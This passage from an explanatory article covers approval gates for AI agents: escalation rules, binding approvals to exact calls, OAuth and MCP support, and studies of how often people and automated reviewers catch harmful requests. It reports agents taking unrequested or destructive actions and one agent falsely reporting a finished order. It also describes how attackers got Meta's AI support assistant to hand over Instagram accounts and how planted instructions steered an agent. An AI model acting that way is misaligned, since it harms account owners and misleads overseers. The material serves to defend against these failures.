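The rule is risky where grants overlap. If one admissible grant has the class auto and another has the class confirm, the first two conditions are both true, and a program that checks them in the printed order will permit the call. A forbid grant doesn't stop a call that an auto grant also covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a safer order, in which deny rules take absolute priority, other rules then allow low-risk actions automatically, and a person decides the rest. Mandato denies unforeseen actions, which may leave the agent stuck, while the other design sends them to a person, which means more interruptions.

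No model output enters Mandato's decision, so an attacker who misleads the agent can change which call it proposes but can't talk the proxy into permitting it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that does use an estimate of success:

escalate ⇔ (*p* < τ) or (the action is irreversible) or (cost > *B*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, τ is the minimum acceptable confidence and *B* is the amount the agent may spend without approval. If *p* comes from the model, an agent that is confidently wrong will pass the first test. But any one condition triggers review, so an irreversible or expensive action still needs review however high *p* is.

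Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements of how well it works. Racioppi accepts that a call can meet every condition and still be a bad idea. The rule limits authority, and whoever receives the escalated request has to supply the judgement.

### Choosing the approver

Mandato sends escalated calls to an oversight console, but the escalation rule doesn't determine who should answer them. The agent shouldn't choose, since it could pick whoever approves most readily. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives the choice to the authorisation server. Depending on its policy, the server may send the request to the user, another person who owns the resource, or an organisational authority such as a manager. For example, if an agent working for one employee requests a file that belongs to another, the file's owner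 may have to approve.

An online shop could write its routing rules like this:

| Request | Approver in working hours | Approver at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of £50 or less | None | None |
| Refund of more than £50 | Finance manager | None available, so the request waits |
| Replacement of the payment key | Engineer responsible for payments | Engineer on call, if the key has leaked |
| Deletion of a production volume | Engineer responsible for the data, and a second engineer | None available, so the agent must ask again |
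| Suspension of a login session that looks stolen | None, but the agent notifies the security team | None, but the agent notifies the security team |

It is usually best to send a request first to the owner of the resource, who can find out who still depends on it. The owner's approval isn't always enough, though. The engineer responsible for a database may know that nobody uses it but not that the company has a legal duty to keep the records. Depending on the type of action, the request may therefore also need approval from someone else, such as a lawyer or a records manager. Requests to reopen a locked account need their own rules because the account's owner may be unable to sign in to approve them.

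Limits on amounts work only if the system adds up related actions. Otherwise, an agent could avoid needing the finance manager's approval by splitting a £500 refund into ten refunds of £50. Kodathala and colleagues built a reference system, Agent Step-Up, that counts a user's actions over time. Its default policy covers every action except reading and requires a new approval when the total passes five actions or $200 within ten minutes. It also requires approval before money or a message goes to a new recipient.

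Time of day affects who can make an informed decision. An engineer on call at three in the morning may be able to judge whether a leaked key needs replacing at once, but not whether an unfamiliar database is safe to delete. Mandato denies any call made outside the permitted hours, so a company that wants a different approver at night has to write a separate mandate or add its own routing rules.

### Letting an agent act alone on reversible measures

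The shop's agent can suspend a suspicious session by itself because the customer can sign in again if the agent was wrong. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies the same idea to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders. In this system, a trained decision model chooses how to investigate an alert, and a language model explains the recommendation to a human analyst.

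SENTINEL-RL sorts actions into three tiers. The system collects information, such as log entries, without asking for approval. It can take reversible measures, such as quarantining an email inbox, after a separate "critic" agent has checked the reasoning. It can take irreversible measures, such as disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network, only after an analyst clicks an approval button. For each action it proposes, the agent must also write an undo script that the analyst can run with one click.

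This arrangement suits tasks where an intruder may reach another computer while the analyst is reading. It also limits the harm from mistakes. On data the model had not seen in training, 91 per cent of the events it flagged were real attacks by a test team. If the system acted on every flag, about nine actions in a hundred would affect legitimate activity. Those errors are much easier to accept when someone can reverse them quickly.

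The tiers are not entirely clear. SENTINEL-RL treats disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although someone can reconnect it, and ending a live session as reversible, although the user may lose unsaved work. The classification seems to depend as much on how disruptive an action is as on the chance of undoing it. Requiring an undo script for every action doesn't solve this, because no script can fully undo an irreversible action.

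The paper also contradicts itself about what the agent may do alone. The tiers allow automatic containment, but the architecture description requires human approval for every infrastructure change, and a summary of the safeguards requires it for every configuration change. The published experiments cover detection, speed and data handling but don't show that the undo scripts work, so they support the detection model more than they support letting the agent act alone.

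### Absent approvers, deputies and silence

An approver may be asleep, on leave or in a meeting, so every request needs a deadline. A sample approval request in Ping Identity's documentation expires after 120 seconds, and an example by Rosomakho and colleagues lasts five minutes. Either is long enough for someone to confirm a payment on a phone. An engineer who needs to check what uses a database will take longer, and a short deadline would pressure her to approve without checking.

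If nobody answers a request before its deadline, the request should lapse and the action should not run. Silence may mean that the approver agrees or that the message never arrived. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), which sets the protocol's rules for asking users questions, defines three responses, "accept", "decline" and "cancel". "Cancel" covers both a user closing the window and a browser failing to load the page. A system that treated cancellation as consent could therefore delete a database because of a browser fault. Treating silence as consent would also let an attacker get approval by sending requests when nobody was awake.

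Refusing by default can also cause harm, since a stolen session stays open while the security team sleeps. The shop can deal with this by having an accountable person decide in advance that the agent may suspend the session, so nobody has to guess what an unanswered message meant.

Deputies reduce the number of requests that lapse. The company should name them in advance, give them the same information as the usual approver and set the time after which a request moves to them. A deputy who requested the action must not approve it, even when everyone else is away. A long list of deputies brings back the danger that the requester will choose a compliant approver, especially if the requester can decide whom to contact first.

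Requiring two approvers makes absence a bigger problem. Suppose each approver has a 90 per cent chance of answering before the deadline, independently of the others. With only two eligible people, the chance that both answer is 0.9² = 0.81. If any two of three people may approve, the chance becomes

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

Adding a third eligible person, while still requiring two approvals, cuts the share of requests that lapse from 19 per cent to about 3 per cent. The real gain would be smaller if all three work the same hours. The system must also show both approvers the same call and hide the first approver's answer from the second, who may otherwise follow it.

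### What makes an approval valid

Kodathala and colleagues say an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and if the approval applies to exactly the action that runs. They borrow the second requirement from European payment rules. When a customer authorises a remote payment, the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee and tie the authentication code to both, so that changing either makes the code invalid.

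The equivalent for an agent is an approval that names the exact operation and all its parameters. "Allow the agent to manage storage" isn't enough, and neither is "delete a volume". Agent Step-Up turns each proposed call into a standard description, Δ, and computes its hash, *H*(Δ). It builds the text on the approval screen from Δ, and keeps the agent's own explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. The approver's phone then signs a message that includes the hash. If the agent comes back with a different call, Δ′, the system checks whether

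*H*(Δ′) = *H*(Δ)

and refuses to run anything if the two differ. If they match, it runs the stored call.

The approval must also expire and work only once. Otherwise, the agent could use Monday's approval of a £400 refund to send the same refund again on Friday. Agent Step-Up gives each request a unique number and an expiry time, and marks the approval as used when it runs the call. The agent libraries that Kodathala and colleagues tested often lacked this protection. In five cases, an approved action ran a second time when the researchers resumed the agent from an earlier state, because the approval had no number or expiry of its own.

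Separation of duties requires that someone other than the agent or the person instructing it approve a sensitive action. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from a two-week study of agents in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. For a small payment, confirmation from the customer who instructed the agent may be enough.

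The answer must also arrive through a channel that the agent can't operate. If an agent asks for a "yes" in a chat window, anyone who can write in that chat may be able to give it. Agent Step-Up sends the request to the user's phone, where the user approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the phone uses to sign the answer. The agent never receives the approval page or the key. It also can't register its own passkey in the user's name, because the first registration requires a one-time code that the user receives separately.

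A passkey signs a message without displaying it, so even on a phone, a malicious approval page could show one action and obtain a signature for another. In the study's simulations, the phone gave no measurable advantage over a trusted approval screen on the agent's own computer, partly because the test never let an attacker take control of that screen. A phone helps if the computer is compromised, and it creates a signed record that an outside auditor can check. It doesn't ensure that the approver reads the request carefully or makes a good decision.

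### When the action changes after approval

The call that runs may differ from the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues could test for this in eight approval mechanisms from agent software libraries. Three ran only the approved call, and one gave partial protection. In the other four, another part of the program or someone able to resume the paused agent could change the call's parameters after approval. The newest release of the Agno library they tested still had this weakness, although an earlier public report had listed only older versions as affected.

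The call can also stay the same while its circumstances change. Suppose an engineer confirms at 10:00 that nothing uses the volume prod-007 and approves its deletion. At 10:20, a colleague connects the order system to the volume. At 10:30, the deletion runs and erases the new orders, even though the target is correct and the approval hasn't expired.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, software that ties each approval to the state of the task when the approver agreed. In the paper's example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and the company then blocks the vendor. The block changes the state of the task, so the approval is no longer valid. The designer has to choose which facts count as part of that state. In a busy system, tying approvals to every change would make them all lapse before anyone could use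 them, but leaving out the vendor's status would allow the payment despite the block.

EffectMatch also checks for side effects. A database may contain a trigger, a rule that makes further changes automatically, so marking the invoice as paid might also create a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch makes the changes inside an open database transaction and compares the approved set *A* with the actual set *E*. It commits them only if

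*E* = *A*

and it can show that *E* includes every change within the area it monitors. In the example, *E* contains the extra notification, so the software rolls back both changes and stops any later step that depends on the invoice. In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct execution through and prevented every incorrect commit that the researchers tried.

EffectMatch can't stop an action once it has reached an outside service. For example, a bank may accept a payment, but its reply to the agent may get lost. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, the vendor receives the money twice. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it sends the payment, so the approval can't be reused after a crash or a lost reply. Someone still has to find out whether the payment went through.

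### What current protocols support

OAuth and the Model Context Protocol each support parts of this process. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a request start on one device while the user signs in and consents on another (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*). According to Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, the application sends a request to the authorisation server and immediately receives a transaction number. The server then contacts the user, often by phone, while the application checks at intervals for the result. Ping Identity's sample checks every three seconds.

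CIBA helps prevent the agent from controlling the answer to an approval request, but it doesn't determine who should approve. In Ping Identity's sample, the application names the user to contact. If the agent controls that field, it can influence who is asked to approve. The sample also requests only a general sign-in permission, which doesn't describe a particular payment or deletion to the user.

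Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, let a request describe an operation in structured fields instead of a broad scope such as "payments". In an example by Rosomakho and colleagues, the fields contain the action (initiating a payment), the account, the amount of £5,000 and the recipient, Example Ltd. An organisation can combine these requests with CIBA to show the details on a separate device.

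Rosomakho and colleagues go further and let the service that receives a request demand approval for it. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) uses the example of an agent that has a valid token and is about to send a $5,000 wire transfer, which existing OAuth rules would not stop. Under the proposal, the process works as follows:

1. The payment service refuses the transfer and returns a signed challenge, which describes the operation, gives the reason for requiring approval and has an expiry time.
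2. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the client application, which sends it to the authorisation server.
3. The server checks the signature, chooses the approver and obtains an answer.
4. If the approver agrees, the server issues a token that describes the approved transfer.
5. The agent presents the token, and the payment service checks it before sending the money.

The agent may add its own description, but the client application must treat that description as advice and base what it shows the user on the signed challenge. This would meet several of the conditions for a valid approval even if the agent's own software had no approval step. Duende Software reports strong interest in the problem among people who work on OAuth, but the proposal is still an individual draft and expires on 27 December 2026 unless it is renewed. *Agent Native Authorization* (2026), a draft submitted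 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would also make an agent pause and obtain a token as proof of approval. Its expiry date was 5 October.

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has rules for permissions and for asking users questions, but neither set is a complete approval system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. If a token lacks a scope it needs, the server can ask for it, and the client then requests that scope along with those it already had. A user who agrees to one file change may therefore give the agent a token that can change many files. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, adds that the protocol has no standard way for a server to make the user sign in again before a sensitive call.

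When a server needs to ask the user a question, it replies that it needs more input. The client asks the user, then resends the original request with the answer. The server can attach a block of data to its reply, which the client must return unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends protecting that data against tampering and including in it the user's identity, a short expiry time and a hash of the request's important parameters. These measures don't prevent an answer from being used more than once, so a server that needs single-use answers has to enforce that separately.

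The server decides what the question says. In an example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the question is "Delete 3 files?", with no file names. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went ahead after the user accepted. The protocol also has a mode that sends the user to a separate web page, where the server can collect an answer without it passing through the client. In either mode, the question goes to whoever is using the client. A company that needs the database owner's approval has to build its own way to send the question to the owner.

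### Do approvals remove the advantage of speed?

Companies use agents partly because they work faster than people, and waiting for an answer can cancel that advantage. The checks themselves take little time. Agent Step-Up took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a call that required approval, excluding network delays. The human decision takes far longer. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that they say includes human approval, but their breakdown ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, before she has read it and decided.

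The usual reply to concerns about delay is that only a small class of actions needs approval. If an agent carried out 1,000 actions a day, one after another, and waited ten minutes for approval of each, it would spend almost seven days waiting on one day's actions. If only one action in a hundred needed approval, it would wait 100 minutes. The delay would matter even less if the agent could work on other tasks in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* proposes this, with the agent receiving a reference number for the pending request and a message when the approver answers.

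This reply depends on how many risky actions the agent takes. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings classed about a fifth of the tools they covered as irreversible. That is a share of tools rather than actions, though, and an agent may read a thousand records for every one it deletes. A company can find its own figure by running the agent with the policy engine recording decisions but not enforcing them, and with test copies in place of anything the agent could damage.

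Standing approvals can reduce the delay for repeated work, such as sending several messages to the same recipient. In Agent Step-Up, a user can tick "allow similar" so that later calls go ahead without another question. The recipients, accounts and file paths must stay the same, but the amount may vary up to a limit, and some free text may also vary. The permission covers one tool in one session, and has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. However, one careless click then authorises several actions.

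## How often approvers catch a harmful request

A valid approval can still let a harmful action through, because the approver may not notice the harm. People approve most of what agents ask to do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. The same users were more selective about plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presented.

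A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all requests. To learn how many harmful requests people catch, researchers have to plant some.

### Catch rates in controlled studies

Anthropic ran the largest such test, with 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing manual prompts with an automated reviewer.

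Other studies had fewer participants and more frequent problems. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Twenty of the volunteers saw an ordinary approval prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet, and 34 of the participants had to allow or deny every action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied approval of finished work by giving 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes left a "silent" defect, which the supplied checks didn't reveal.

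| Study | Reviewers | How common the problems were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defect in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | Half of requests | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

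The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but Anthropic's test was the only one in which dangerous requests were rare, as they are in most real work, and its testers caught the smallest share. When half the requests are bad, people soon learn to look for them, so the higher figures probably overstate how many approvers would catch in real work.

Skill and the type of problem also matter. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, and the rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Yan's figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

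### An invented example with 10,000 requests

Suppose that a company's agents make 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and that a reviewer rejects 60 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, though the 60 per cent is close to Yan's result. On average:

- Harmful requests caught: 10 × 0.60 = 6
- Harmful requests approved: 10 × 0.40 = 4
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

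About 94 per cent of this reviewer's rejections are therefore false alarms. Colleagues will complain about the 100 blocked requests long before anyone notices the four harmful ones that were approved, which puts pressure on the reviewer to approve more. If the reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, between eight and nine of the ten would be approved.

A company can measure its own approvers by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally sending them a dangerous-looking request that can't run.

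### Why approvers miss harmful requests

Researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When machines take over routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when a machine fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable machines less closely, and described automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence.

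Habituation means responding less to something as it recurs. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change over several months. They analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code from 400 reviewers, each of whom had done at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Between the first and last tenths of their experience, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent.

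General leniency doesn't explain the rise, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. But the agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They read the fall in comments as a sign that reviewers were inspecting less, though better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The study is therefore consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it.

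People trust a system more as it succeeds. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to do a good job. Participants in the programming study rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These two figures come from only 12 and 6 people, respectively.

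Experienced users also change how they supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run without approval prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own text published in The Greek Courier, suggests that trust builds gradually, but adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting they never liked. Interrupting suits a long coding task with a person watching, but it would have been little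 use at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

Approvers can also lack the context they need. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so an approver who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file damage and found a simpler version of the problem in 31 of them, where the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, runs whatever that script contains.

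Interviewees told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that learns from past approvals what to allow in future could therefore keep allowing actions that someone approved because they were tired.

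Finally, approvers often rely on an account written by the agent they are judging, and a summary of sensible steps can hide the one that went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed the agent's report that it had added three items to a food order, though the browser showed only two. In later tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's "reasonable" process.

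### Fewer prompts

Asking people to approve fewer requests should leave them more attention for each one. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with an assumed model of fatigue and no human subjects. In the simulation, fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

Yan tested the idea on 35 participants, who set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they were no more careful with the prompts that remained. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions outside the task, compared with 60 per cent among people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about one of those actions, they approved it two times out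 of three.

It still makes sense to cut needless prompts, because people who get too many turn them off. Users had enabled automatic approval in 80 of the 290 file-damage reports. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

### Better previews of consequences

Hossain and colleagues gave each group of 20 volunteers a different display. The ordinary prompt briefly described the action. The next display added the command's exact details, and another added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The last contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones to state the consequence, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

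| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further. After adjustment, the plausible range ran from about 20 percentage points better than the log to 4 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

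The share of harmless requests refused also rose, to 14.2 per cent. At that rate, a reviewer would block about 1,400 harmless requests in the invented example. People would probably refuse a smaller share of harmless requests if fewer than half of all requests were harmful, but they might also catch a smaller share of the harmful ones.

A clearer display can also give false reassurance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned Magentic-UI's display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Detailed previews are therefore best for a few serious actions, such as deleting a production database, where a delay of half a minute matters little and the approver has time to check the facts.

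### Automated first review

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate AI model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so neither can influence the reviewer to approve an action. A quick filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reconsiders them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person.

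Anthropic and its partners measured the reviewer on several kinds of action:

| Actions tested | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' harmless actions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17 per cent could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. If the first two rates are accurate, the reviewer would catch about eight of the ten harmful requests in the invented example and block about 40 harmless ones, which is better than the imaginary human on both counts.

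Auto mode does worse when the user's wishes are unclear. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without agreeing to overwrite the project's history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of risky actions. Many of these were file edits that never reached the reviewer. The scenarios were built to be difficult, so 81 per cent isn't an estimate for everyday work, but the lower rates may not hold when requests are unclear.

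Evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The handling of flagged actions matters as much as the automated reviewer's error rate, because a person who is only shown another prompt may approve the action anyway. In another part of Yan's study, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to a person, including all seven that went beyond the task. The 44 participants still approved those seven 46 per cent of the time.

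An automated reviewer can't provide a second person's approval where separation of duties requires it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### A second human

In the invented example, a second reviewer with the same error rates would reduce the average number of harmful requests that get through to

10 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 1.6

but only if the two reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If either can reject a request, the number of harmless requests blocked would also rise to about 199. At the other extreme, if the second reviewer misses everything the first one misses, four harmful requests still get through.

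Yan's results suggest that approvers tend to make the same mistakes. Thirty of 34 people approved the call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. If two people picked at random from that group had to approve each action separately, both would approve about 20 per cent of the unrequested actions on average, compared with 16 per cent if their errors were independent. In the invented example, about 2.0 harmful requests would get through instead of 1.6. For the airport call alone, both would approve 78 per cent of the time.

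Anthropic's figures show the same problem when a person serves as a backup to an automated reviewer. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, but they caught six.

These calculations use data from people who decided alone, so they don't measure how two colleagues behave together. Colleagues may share the same training and read the same misleading preview, and each may assume that the other has checked. A company can make their errors less alike by giving them different things to check. One engineer could check that the agent has named the right database, while another looks up which programs still use it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but tested neither.

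### What organisations say they allow

A survey published in October 2026 suggests that many organisations are reducing human approval before they can fully check the results. Its sponsor, Illumio, is a security company that sells ways to limit what software can reach. The survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). According to Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70 per cent said that they now let AI take decisions and actions that "would have required human approval a year ago". Only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84 per cent said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems.

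Both journalists paraphrase the questions. A company could belong to the 70 per cent because it let an agent sort support tickets, so the figure doesn't mean that 70 per cent allow privileged actions without approval. Lagonsin reports much lower numbers for more specific questions: 29 per cent were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26 per cent with it granting or revoking access.

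VentureBeat's figures are higher for a differently worded question. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56 per cent of organisations already deploying autonomous agents either allowed certain production changes with only automated checks or were building systems to allow them within a year. The figure was 75 per cent in July, and the 19-point fall may be due as much to differences in who answered as to any change of policy.

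Few individual developers keep records either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20 per cent of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions. Without records, a company may never learn which harmful requests its approvers let through.

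## Who may hand an account back during recovery

An engineer who reviews a deletion can look up which programs use the database, but someone who reviews an account recovery has to decide, without the usual evidence, whether a stranger owns the account. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe recovery as the process for a user who has lost control of the passwords, phones or keys needed to sign in, so it is meant to let in people who can't pass the normal check.

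Whoever controls recovery therefore controls the account. Suppose an impostor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past the login page and a 1 in 100 chance of fooling the recovery process. If the two chances are independent and either route is enough, the impostor's overall chance is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000) × (1 − 1/100) ≈ 1/100

A stronger password would make almost no difference to this figure.

### The Instagram takeovers

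In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. It could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts*. Within weeks, attackers were using it to take over other people's accounts.

In the method reported in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support Assistant*, the attacker used a VPN to appear to be in the same country as the target. He started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link his own email address to the target's account. The assistant sent a reset link to that address, and he chose a new password. In a video that 404 Media describes, the attacker also offers to send the assistant a code. The code probably went to the new address, in which case it showed only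 that he could read his own email.

Attackers shared instructions on Telegram. Accounts reportedly taken around this time included those of the Obama White House, Sephora and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. SecurityWeek reported that many high-profile accounts were sold afterwards.

Meta's High Touch Support tool helped people who were locked out of Instagram. According to the company's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, the tool sent reset links to email addresses it should have rejected because they didn't match the ones on the accounts. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later.

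The same entry gives a total of 20,225 people affected, without specifying whether that is a US or a worldwide figure. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 people there was an upper bound, because some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The count included everyone whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an intruder had probably entered. SecurityWeek reports the same caution about the total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*, from this week in security, therefore wrongly presents the figure as a minimum when it says "at least 20,225". The count does leave out people whose passwords an attacker reset but whose second factor kept the attacker out.

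Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta told Nebraska that attackers could sign in only to accounts whose owners hadn't turned it on. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram Accounts*, reported instead that changing the email address let attackers complete the two-factor check. Meta's version is more credible because Meta can see the login records and gave its version in a formal notice. In the press version, a code sent to the attacker's new address may have been mistaken for the owner's second factor.

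### Where the missing check belonged

Meta and the press also described the cause differently. In press reports, attackers simply asked a chatbot for other people's accounts and it gave them access. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had left the email address unchecked. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that some internal checks had failed but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

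These accounts are compatible. The attackers' videos show what they typed and how the assistant responded, but not what the software behind it was supposed to do. Meta had access to that software, but also had a reason to protect the reputation of a product it launched in March. Its statement that the tool worked is also narrow, since by its own account the tool accepted requests for reset links and the system then sent the links to strangers.

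Each version implies a different fix. If Meta relied on the model to refuse suspicious requests, an attacker could persuade the model to comply, and the check should have been in ordinary software. If Meta's version is right, ordinary software already made the check, but at least one route to a reset link bypassed it. That would resemble the fault at Railway, where the dashboard delayed a deletion but the API did not. The check would then need to be in the operation that issues the link, so that every route passes through it.

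Both problems have the same remedy, which is to stop the caller from choosing the recipient. The operation could take either of two forms:

```
send_reset_link(account, address)    the caller supplies the address
send_reset_link(account)             the service looks up the stored address
```

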